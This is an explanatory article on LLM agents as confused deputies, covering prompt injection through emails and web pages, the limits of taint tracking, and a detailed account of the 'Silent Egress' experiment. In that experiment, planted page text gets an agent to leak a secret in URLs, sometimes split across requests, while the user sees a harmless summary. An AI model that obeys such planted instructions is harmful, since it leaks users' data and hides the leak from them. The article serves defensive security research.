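# LLM agents as confused deputies: URLs and file paths chosen by an attacker

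## The confused deputy, and how an agent comes to hold a URL or a file path

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions as well as writing text. The model picks from a set of tools, which are functions for jobs such as fetching a web page, opening a file or sending an email, and the surrounding software runs whichever tool the model picks. Much of what the model reads, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents, comes from strangers. A stranger can plant a sentence in one of these that gets the agent to fetch a URL or open a file the stranger chose. The tool does so with the permissions of the machine or account it runs on.

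In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, because the program cannot determine whose request it is carrying out. The term dates from 1988 and comes from an accident with a compiler.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file where it would write optional debugging output.

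Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX named STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory. SYSX also held a file named BILL, which contained the company's billing information.

A user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

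Every component had worked as designed, but the compiler ran with two authorities at once, the permissions of the user who ran it and its own license. It needed the license to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output. A request to open a file consisted of little more than a name, which did not indicate which authority should apply. If the operating system had considered only the user's permissions when the compiler asked to open the debugging output file, it would have refused.

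Hardy considered several checks that the compiler might make on the file name and rejected them all. He also noticed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong, though nobody had changed it, when somebody granted the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose.

### Ambient authority and the capability

In computer security, a principal is a person or program whose permissions count in an access decision. The compiler acted for two principals, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was acting for at a given moment. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix function that opens a file. A program supplies a file name but no credential, and the request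 succeeds or fails depending on the permissions of the account running the program. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through.

Tymshare fixed the hole by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the user's authority then failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had also grown so complex that Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

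His preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses only that one when it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the file that should receive it. A user without write access to BILL has no capability for writing to it, and typing its name has no effect because the compiler no longer opens files by name. Every Unix system has a similar mechanism. A program can receive a file that another program has already opened and write to it without needing its name.

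Hardy worked at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was based on capabilities, so he was not a neutral judge of them. Miller and colleagues also advocate capabilities, but they claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that cannot be confused in this way, not that it guarantees one. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works still has the same problem, so it must also keep track of what each capability is for.

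URLs and file paths are like the file name in the Tymshare case. Anyone can write one, including people who could never use it, because permission to act on it is granted separately.

### Two conventional forms of the problem

Long before LLM agents, web programmers knew of two flaws in which an outsider supplies a URL or file path. Each has an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation runs for the US government.

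In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose, from the server's own position in the network. The example in MITRE's *CWE-918* is a web page that takes a URL from a visitor, fetches it and displays the result. A visitor can enter the address of an administration panel that only machines inside the company can reach. The company's firewall would block a request from the visitor, but it allows the server's request, and the page then displays the panel to the visitor.

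Path traversal means naming a file so that a program opens something outside the directory it was meant to stay in. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes a social networking site that stores each user's profile as a file in one directory. The program builds the file's path by joining the directory's name to a username that the visitor types. A visitor can make the path point to the system's password file by typing a username that contains steps up to parent directories. The operating system opens the file because the program has permission to read it.

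Both cases repeat the compiler's accident. The visitor supplies a name, and the program acts on it with its own authority, without checking whether the visitor is allowed to access what it refers to. MITRE's catalogue lists SSRF as a special case of the confused deputy. It classifies path traversal under wrongly resolved names instead, though a note in *CWE-441*, MITRE's confused deputy entry, points out that there too the program already has authorization to access the files. The same note says it could be argued that most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including buffer overflows, involve a confused deputy. The term is not much use when applied that broadly. It explains most where one can identify both who chose the name and whose permission was used to act on it.

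### What the model contributes and what the host contributes

An agent works in a loop. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and any text the agent has retrieved go into one sequence of text, the context. The model reads the context and produces more text, which is sometimes an answer for the user and sometimes a tool call. A tool call is structured output that names a tool and its arguments, which ordinary code then executes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host runs the tool and returns the result to the model, where it may influence what the model does next.

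The model only supplies a string, such as a URL or a path, as a tool argument. The tool then uses the network or disk with the access of its host, meaning the machine, process or account in which it runs. Some of that access comes from the host's position on the network. A fetch tool on a company server can reach internal pages that are closed to the outside, and one on a laptop can reach services that accept connections only from that laptop. The host may also store credentials, such as an API key or an access token, and attach them to requests. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of a static key is enough to authorize a call, so the service receiving the call cannot tell whether the user wanted it or an attacker provoked it. A file tool running under someone's account can also, by default, open whatever that person can open.

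Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets separate server programs offer tools to an agent. Surapani and colleagues cite research finding that these servers frequently run with broad access to the host, and a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Hardy's remark about timing applies to each of these tools. A fetch function that is harmless on an isolated test machine becomes a way into a company's network when somebody installs it on a server there, even though its code hasn't changed.

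### Indirect prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes without his surname, explains why the shared context matters. In a database, he writes, instructions are something the engine does and data is something it stores or uses in a query, and programmers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes sentences from a stranger's document as well as the user's request.

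An outsider can exploit this without access to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the model's user or operator hides instructions in content the model reads. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve him for interview.

Greshake and colleagues (2023) first described the attack in full in *Not what you've signed up for*, and the programmer Simon Willison credits them with the term. They wrote that people had until then assumed that whoever prompts the model is its user. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model and lets the model call outside services, an attacker can affect users remotely by planting prompts where the application is likely to retrieve them. They classified the resulting threats and demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on real systems.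 For example, they used invisible text in a web page to attack Bing Chat, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that answered questions about the page on screen.

Combining the two ideas gives an SSRF flaw in which the attacker never sends the server a URL. MITRE lists a real example, a framework for building LLM applications in which prompt injection could force the service to retrieve data from an arbitrary address. CVE Find's *CWE-918 Details* identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2023-32786. MITRE's catalogue doesn't record whether it has been fixed. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, rates this form as more powerful than classical SSRF because the attacker can write plain language and need not know the format of any request. This does seem to take less effort, but the attacker gives up some control because the model may ignore the planted text,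 whereas Hardy's compiler did the same thing every time.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether "confused deputy" is the right label here. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for actions that reach a target the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. Formally, (agent, target) is in R, the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, and (user, target) is not. An employee who may not see the payroll database, but gets it by asking an agent that may, fits this definition. A poisoned email usually does not, because the user is entitled to everything the agent opens and only the sender is not. *Silent Egress* does apply the term to planted text, but there the deputy is confused about what the principal intended, whereas traditionally it was confused about which principal it served. Hardy's own account covers all of these cases because it requires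 only that one party's authority be used on a target another party chose, and that other party can be the sender of an email as well as the user.

### From a sentence in an email to the argument of a tool

The path from a stranger's text to a tool is easiest to see in a harmless example. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to check her mail for the town library's opening hours this week. The assistant has two tools, one that reads mail and one that fetches web pages. Her inbox contains the library's newsletter, with the sentence "Our holiday opening hours are on this page" and a link.

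1. Mara's request enters the context, after the system prompt and the tool descriptions. It contains no URL.
2. The model emits a call to the mail tool. Ordinary code logs in with Mara's stored credential and adds the text of the newsletter to the context, link included.
3. The model emits a second call. This one names the fetch tool, and its argument is the link, copied from the newsletter.
4. Ordinary code reads the argument and sends the request from wherever the host sits on the network, with whatever credentials the tool attaches.
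5. The text of the page enters the context, and the model writes Mara her answer. It could equally have found another link there and gone on.

Mara gets her opening hours and the library gets a reader, but the newsletter's editor chose the URL, and Mara never saw it. By the fourth step the code has only a string, which would be identical if Mara had typed it herself.

A hostile sender needs only this route. He writes a different URL, perhaps one inside the network of Mara's employer or one that the model is meant to complete with private information from her other mail, and adds a sentence that makes fetching it sound like part of the job. Similarly, if the agent has a tool that opens files, a line in a shared document can name a path, and the tool will open that file with Mara's permissions.

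## Why checking a URL or path does not show who chose it

Ordinary code can inspect the URL or path in a tool call before acting on it. Web programmers have checked such strings for decades, and the same checks stop some attacks when used in an agent's tools. But the checks rest on assumptions that fail when a language model reads a stranger's text and then calls the tool.

### What a conventional check takes for granted

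Suppose Mara's employer has a web page with a box for a URL. Staff and suppliers can both log in to it. A server fetches whatever URL the visitor enters and displays the result. A programmer who wanted to protect this page against SSRF would rely on four assumptions:

1. Untrusted input enters at a known point, in this case the box.
2. Code carries the input traceably to the sensitive operation. The programmer can follow the variable from the box to the line that sends the request.
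3. A bad value has a recognisable form, such as an address inside the company's network.
4. The program knows who is asking when it checks access, because the visitor has logged in.

Security researchers call a flaw "taint-style" when untrusted input flows into a sensitive operation (a "sink"). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) includes path traversal among these flaws and notes that researchers have traditionally studied them in conventional software, from operating system kernels to web applications. One method, taint tracking, labels data by its source and copies the label whenever code copies or transforms the data. The tracker can then stop labelled data before it reaches a sink. This works because every step is an explicit instruction that the tracker can follow.

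The same paper observes that LLMs may become a new source of untrusted input for existing sinks. Unlike the text in a web form field, which comes from one visitor, a model's output may reflect the wishes of its user, its developer and anyone whose writing it has processed.

### The same link in a form and in an inbox

Suppose the company's payment site approves an invoice when somebody with the right permission opens the invoice's approval link. Invoice 4471 comes from a printer supplier, and its approval link is a well-formed URL on the company's own site.

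Mara enters the link in the web form. The server sees that she may approve invoices and fetches it. On another day the supplier logs in with his own account and enters the same link, and the server refuses because suppliers may not approve invoices. Any check on the string gives the same result both times, so the refusal depends entirely on the login. (An attacker can also try to make Mara's browser submit the form without her knowledge. Websites guard against this by putting a secret value in the form that other sites can't read.)

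Now Mara uses an agent that logs in to her mail and the payment site as her. In one run, she asks it to summarise her inbox and approve invoice 4471. In another, she asks only for the summary, but the supplier's email includes an instruction for assistants to open the approval link as part of summarising. If the model follows the instruction, it emits the same tool call as in the first run.

| Run | Who chose to open the link | Whose identity the access check sees | Result |
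|---|---|---|---|
| Form, Mara submits | Mara | Mara | Allowed, correctly |
| Form, supplier submits | Supplier | Supplier | Refused, correctly |
| Agent, Mara asks for approval | Mara | Mara | Allowed, correctly |
| Agent, supplier's email asks for approval | Supplier | Mara | Allowed, wrongly |

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and a message in the inbox requests a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service authenticates its caller correctly but cannot detect that an email caused the call.

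However refined, a check on the link cannot distinguish the two agent runs. Gallo (2026) proves a general version of this in *Proof-of-Continuity*. A policy based only on the operation, the resource and the authority the program holds must give the same verdict on two events that match in all three, because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. To distinguish such events, a policy must also use information about how the request came about, which Gallo calls its lineage.

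The agent also has no single entry point for untrusted input, which can arrive through any tool that returns text, sometimes without anyone requesting it. *Silent Egress* describes assistants that automatically preview any URL mentioned in a conversation, which adds page titles and metadata that the user never sees to the context. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, but strangers can leave instructions there. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping separate records of who delegated authority to whom and where content came from, and checking both at each tool call.

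The form of a value also doesn't show who chose it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a command to delete a particular file, which is the same whether a user wants to tidy up or an attacker wants to destroy data. The paper concludes that security is a relation between an action and its context. The agent can't ignore all outside instructions, because someone who asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey the line about the oven temperature. Filtering incoming text for suspicious phrases doesn't solve the problem either. As David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways.

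### How taint disappears inside a model

The remaining assumption is that code carries the input to the sink in a way that can be traced. If that were true, a tracker could label the supplier's email as untrusted and check whether the label reached the payment tool. Conventional trackers follow values through memory locations and registers. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses three cases from its own set of test scenarios to explain why this method doesn't carry over to LLM agents.

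In one case, a web page contains a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's language and include it in a research memo. The agent writes the memo without copying any exact text from the note, so a tracker that searches for copied strings finds no match.

In another example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent then calls a tool that sends them there, instead of passing them to a tool that runs code as it normally would. Cai and colleagues say that such attacks leave no data footprint at the sink. That seems too strong here, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a string match would find it. The claim does hold when planted text only influences the agent's choice among tools and addresses it already had.

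In their third case, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and copies the figures into a report. If the labels existed only during the first session, the tracker cannot connect the two events.

A model can write a URL that appears nowhere in its input. Suppose an email in Portuguese says that a museum's timetable is on its website, on the page named after the current month. The model may know the museum's address from training, take the month from the system prompt and translate it into English. It can also rewrite part of a URL in another encoding. A search of the inbox for the finished URL would find nothing, even though the email determined where the request went. Finding the URL in an email also does not prove that the email led to the request. The approval link for invoice 4471 was in the supplier's email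 in both runs, including the one where Mara asked for the approval herself.

Research on programming languages describes more exactly what is missing. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) summarises work by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, who studied confused deputy attacks in a small formal language. In a value attack, the adversary controls a value that the deputy then writes somewhere privileged. In an attack by implicit influence, the adversary controls a condition that determines which privileged write happens. A tracker that follows only values misses the second attack, so Rajani and colleagues also label the program's current position. When execution enters the body of an "if" or a "while", the position takes on the label of the condition, and every write inside must also pass a check against that label. They prove that this prevents confused deputy attacks in their language.

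An agent's decisions have no "if" statement that a tracker could attach the label to. Cai and colleagues say the model branches invisibly within its weights. As the nearest equivalent, a tracker could treat the whole model call as one condition that depends on everything in the context, but every later tool call would then carry every label in the context.

This is cautious, but it follows from how these models work, since each new token depends on all the text before it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, propose a way to measure this dependence in bits. They perturb the numerical representation of one stretch of the input and estimate how much the model's output reveals about the change. In their example, an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent does so. The planted instruction accounts for 82 bits of influence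 on the recommendation, the employer's own criteria for 27, and the remaining neutral text for 16. These are local estimates around one prompt, but even the neutral text scores well above zero. Untrusted text will nearly always have some influence on a tool call, so it is more useful to ask how much, but somebody then has to decide what level is acceptable.

### The cost of labelling everything

Once a model has read anything untrusted, the safe response is to treat all of its output as untrusted. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), how to pass labels through an LLM is still an open problem, and the only justified assumption for now is that the output carries the union of all the input labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a basic planner that works this way. It keeps one label for the conversation, combines it with the label of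 each new message, and attaches the result to every tool call and argument. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative.

A rule that untrusted data may not trigger payments blocks the supplier's attack. It also blocks Mara's own request for the approval if the agent has already read her inbox, because the context carries the same label either way. If the rule also covers fetching web pages, the agent can no longer look up the library's opening hours from the newsletter. Labels are never removed, so one email from a stranger restricts the rest of the session.

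Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, asked whether a better arrangement of agents sharing a task could prevent this accumulation, known as label creep. They used a simulation with no LLM. Each task was a set of tool calls, some of which introduced a high-sensitivity label, and any agent that received labelled context kept the label from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a high label or ran under one.

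With five agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, sending every message through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout, in which agents that depend on each other's results communicate directly. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout did not prevent the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a way to remove labels safely. Their labels track secrecy rather than trust, but both kinds of label accumulate by the same rule. The measure probably overstates the loss in practice, since a policy need not block every call that runs under a high label.

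When a program puts its data into a fixed prompt, a developer can be more selective about which data to treat as reaching the model's output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts what can happen to such data into 25 categories. For example, the model may compress the data, reformat it, ignore it, or use it only to set something like the length of the answer. The category depends on the prompt as well as the data, so the same variable can fall into different categories in different prompts. Uncategorised data counts as reaching the output. This approach should help with a function that always summarises one document in one format, but it is less clear how it would help with an inbox agent, whose context is different at every step. Other researchers are rebuilding taint tracking around the model itself.

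### What validation still achieves

Some requests are wrong whoever makes them, so code can refuse them without knowing who chose the URL or path, provided that it compares addresses and paths correctly. A tool for reading public web pages doesn't need to accept URLs that open local files or addresses inside the company's network. An agent that summarises a folder of reports doesn't need access to the directory where the user keeps login keys. David C recommends relying on safeguards of this kind, which limit what the system can do and don't involve an LLM, rather than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

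Refusals like these also limit what a successful injection can achieve. David C advises assuming that an attacker who can steer the model has direct access to its tools. A fetch tool that cannot reach internal addresses is much less useful to that attacker, even if his email persuades the model.

Validation doesn't help when the right answer depends on who asked. The approval link passes every format check, and it would pass an allowlist too, because Mara's work requires the payment site. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections a program can use. A sandbox may stop a command that deletes the whole disk, but it cannot determine whether the user's task authorizes sending a particular email.

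Requiring the agent to state the purpose of each call, and checking that as well, would probably not solve the problem, because the model would write the statement and an attacker who can influence the call can presumably influence the statement too. Surapani and colleagues warn about policies that rest on "attributes produced by the very model" they are meant to govern. They also describe a trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one close to the resource, which can often identify only who holds the credential.

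### The dispute over the name

Researchers agree that the supplier's email is an attack, but not on whether it makes Mara's agent a confused deputy, mostly because they differ on who counts as the requester.

Gallo gives a formal definition. A privilege (o, r) is permission to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

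1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

If U is Mara, the definition fails at the first condition, because she is allowed to approve invoices. If U is the supplier, he lacks the privilege, the agent has it, and the agent used it because of what he wrote. But it is unclear whether an email to Mara is a request to her agent. Gallo defines a request as a message between the entities that carry out the steps of a task, and a supplier who plants a sentence in an email is only loosely one of those entities.

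Later in the paper, Gallo refines the test to compare the action with C₀, the subset of the requester's privileges that she selected for this task. If Mara asked only for a summary, approving an invoice lies outside C₀ even though it is within her privileges. Gallo himself treats prompt injection this way. If a user has authorized an agent only to summarise a document, a planted instruction to delete files cannot be a valid continuation of the task. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a follow-up, keeps this test.

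The refined version gives the right answer in both of Mara's runs, but only if something turns her sentence into a set of privileges, a step the paper assumes. This step is difficult for URLs. When Mara asked about the library, her task had to include opening links found in her mail, and privileges broad enough to allow that also cover a hostile link. Gallo also acknowledges that a manipulated agent could wrongly treat an action that a request caused as its own initiative, in which case the requester's limits would not apply at all.

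Mara's agent is not a confused deputy under the narrower definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because Mara is the authenticated user and may approve the invoice herself. The supplier's email would count as indirect prompt injection under the paper's definitions, which require an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Both conditions are met when Mara has asked for a summary.

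The case gets harder if Mara tells the agent to "deal with the invoices". Approving invoice 4471 now arguably serves her task, even though the supplier chose it. The paper discusses a similar case, in which a recipe page tells a cooking agent which payment method to use, and calls it a violation even though the purchase serves the task. Its combined formula doesn't support this verdict. The formula requires every action to serve the task, but it also allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. The condition on sources therefore excludes nothing that the first requirement allows, and a stranger's URL would pass if it looked helpful.

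*Silent Egress* describes a confusion about intent, which fits the supplier's email well, since Mara wanted a summary and the agent acted as if she wanted an approval. It also covers the harder case, because she presumably didn't mean that suppliers could approve their own invoices. But an agent can misread its user without any attacker, and nobody would call that a confused deputy. The paper excludes such cases by also requiring that a less privileged source manipulated the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines the same two elements: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Kairos* (2026) likewise applies the term to an agent that follows injected instructions while staying within the authority its sandbox grants.

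The choice of definition matters because each suggests a different fix. Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* describes a medical assistant that shows patients other people's records. This fits the narrower definition, and the natural fix is to give the agent no more access than the patient using it. That would not help Mara, whose agent already has only her permissions.

David C reports a rule for Mara's situation from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that had read the supplier's email could then do only what the supplier may do, so its attempt to open the approval link would fail. It would also fail in the other run, where Mara had asked for the approval, unless the agent opened the link before reading her mail.

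## An experiment: a page summary that triggers a hidden request

In February 2026, four researchers at eBay measured how often a model obeys an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. In their experiment, described in *Silent Egress* ("egress" is network traffic that leaves a system), a user asks an agent to summarise a page. The page contains an instruction to send a web request to another server, with private data inside the URL.

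### The set-up

The agent was a Python program on the researchers' own machine. It used a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and a system prompt that explained only how to write a tool call. The researchers put a secret, such as an API key, directly in the context. Each run had five steps:

1. The user's message asked for a summary of the page, in the same words every time.
2. The software fetched the page and copied its title, description, body and link text into the context, up to 500 characters of each. It kept comments in the page's code, which a browser doesn't display.
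3. One of these fields held the planted instruction. It described a web request as a routine check to make before answering, and told the model to include the secret in the URL.
4. If the model emitted the tool call, ordinary code sent the request, and a server playing the attacker's part recorded it.
5. The model wrote its answer to the user.

The researchers varied where they planted the text (title, description, body or link text) and whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, which forward a visitor from one address to another. The planted text asked either for one request containing the whole secret or for four requests with a piece in each, which the researchers call sharding. They ran each of the 16 configurations (4 × 2 × 2) 30 times.

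### How often the request went out

A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The number of successful runs out of 30 was as follows:

| Place of the planted text | One request, direct | One request, redirected | Four requests, direct | Four requests, redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 30 | 30 | 23 | 25 |
| Description | 29 | 29 | 18 | 21 |
| Title | 30 | 30 | 25 | 27 |
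| Link text | 30 | 30 | 25 | 21 |

Redirects made almost no difference. When the instruction asked for one request, where it was placed hardly mattered either, and the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs. With four requests, it succeeded in 185 of 240. The researchers suggest that the model lost track of the pieces and that a longer instruction had to compete with the rest of the page, which seems plausible for a model of this size.

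In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless answer. Anyone who tested this agent by reading its replies would have missed nearly all the leaks, so the researchers were right to count requests at the receiving server instead.

In 120 controls with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. These controls were probably too easy, because the harmless pages presumably didn't contain the server's address, and a model can hardly send a request to an address it has never seen. Pages that included the address as an ordinary link would have better tested whether the instruction caused the request.

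The evidence on sharding is weaker. The paper measures leaks with a quantity called Leak@k, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k requests:

Leak@k = |{r ∈ R : ∃ i ≤ k, sensitive(reqᵢ(r))}| / |R|

Here R is the set of runs and reqᵢ(r) is the i-th request in run r. A run that counts toward Leak@1 also counts toward Leak@3, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But the paper reports 26.3% for Leak@1 and 15.8% for Leak@3 in the sharded runs. The Leak@1 figure matches the average of the eight sharded configurations, so the mistake is probably in the Leak@3 figure.

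Even the first figure is hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, any fragment of the secret counts as a leak. Requests arrived in 77% of sharded runs, but the first request contained a recognised fragment in only 26%. Either the model often sent requests with no piece of the secret in them, or the detector failed to recognise the pieces. The paper treats the low figure as a sign of stealth, but it could equally mean that the attack usually failed. The share of runs in which all four pieces arrived would help to settle this. The paper defines that measure and never reports it. (Its worked example also cuts a 20-character key into four pieces of four characters, which loses the end of the key.)

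### Defences in the prompt and in the network

The researchers then tried several defences against one of the most reliable attacks, a single request planted in the body of a page that the agent reached directly. They tested each one 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
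| Delimiters | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect filter | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt instructed the model to follow only the user's instructions and to treat web content as data. The delimiters were tags around the fetched text, with a note that everything between them was untrusted. The tags had no effect by themselves, and adding them to the stricter prompt lowered the count from 20 of 30 runs to 17, which could easily be chance. The stricter prompt did help, but 30 runs give only a rough estimate of how much. The 95% confidence interval for the 66.7% rate is about 49% to 81%.

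A domain allowlist is a list of the only sites a tool may contact. The model still attempted the request in all 30 runs, and the code blocked it each time because the attacker's domain was not on the list. The researchers had deliberately chosen a domain outside the list, so this result was certain, but it shows that the defence doesn't depend on the model refusing the request. The list had only four entries, and it presumably didn't apply to the automatic page preview, since the hostile text still reached the model. An agent that reads the web for its users needs access to far more sites, and an attacker may be able to send data through one of them, as the paper warns.

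The attacker did not try to get around the remaining filters. The redirect filter blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and URLs whose path contains one of five suspicious words. The path of the attack's URL contained one of these words, "collect", which a real attacker would replace with another word.

The low attempt rates for the last two filters are puzzling. The keyword filter looks for strings such as "password" in a URL, and the entropy filter looks for values that seem random. Both inspect a request after the model has written it, so neither should affect whether the model writes one. The paper suggests that the model sometimes encoded the secret and so avoided the keywords. If so, those requests would have passed the filter and reached the attacker, but none did.

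The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking values while the entropy filter is active, but its description doesn't indicate that anyone told the model about the monitoring. The filter would also have missed the paper's own example key, which has about 3.85 bits of entropy per character. It blocks only values above 4.0, measured as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of each character in the value. More likely, the researchers counted attempts differently for these two filters or changed something else in the set-up. Until somebody repeats the test, the zeros for these filters are poor evidence that they work.

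The paper also doesn't report whether the agent still produced a summary when the defences were on. This matters because a defence can stop an attack by preventing the agent from doing its task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that, under one attack, an agent protected by PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags, finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks.

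### Rates for current models

The researchers acknowledge that their set-up favours the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt contained no security rules, and the format of a tool call was explicit. They still suspect that their results understate the risk in larger models, because models that are better at following instructions should also be better at following planted ones. They didn't test this, and measurements from 2026 mostly suggest the opposite, because developers now train models to ignore planted instructions.

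Much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of individual indirect injection attempts, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that the Sol figure describes OpenAI's test environments and is not the probability of a breach in real use.

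Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The test uses attacks that the security company Gray Swan collects in public contests. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes one contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. They had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, much as in the eBay experiment, and they succeeded at least once against every model.

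Both developers also report how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Gray Swan now publishes its own results in a public tracker, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's figures.

| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's tests, via Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic's tests, via Schneier |
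| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic's tests, via Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's tests, via Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, via iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, via iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results because the two developers used different sets of attacks. OpenAI's set had 1,810 attacks, while Anthropic's had 1,130, according to the technology site TechFeed. Astra's 8.5% therefore isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

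The differences between models are much larger than that. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, as the eBay researchers did with Qwen. Another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.7% on the same tracker, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Someone who builds an agent on such a model today may still see rates close to those in the eBay experiment.

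Model size alone doesn't explain this. Help Net Security reports that researchers trained small models, one with only 4 billion parameters, to check before each action whether it served the user's request. After this training, ready-made injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on a public set of agent tasks.

Written rules still make a difference in some newer models, but not all. OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and tested them in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data leaks from 14.1% to 8.8%, but Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tests were more about careless handling of data than planted text, so they are only indirect evidence about injection.

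### Attackers who adapt

The 15 attempts in these tests come from a fixed collection. A real attacker can see that an email failed and rewrite it.

The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. The environments also differed, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap. In a web browser, professional testers had a 31% success rate before safeguards.

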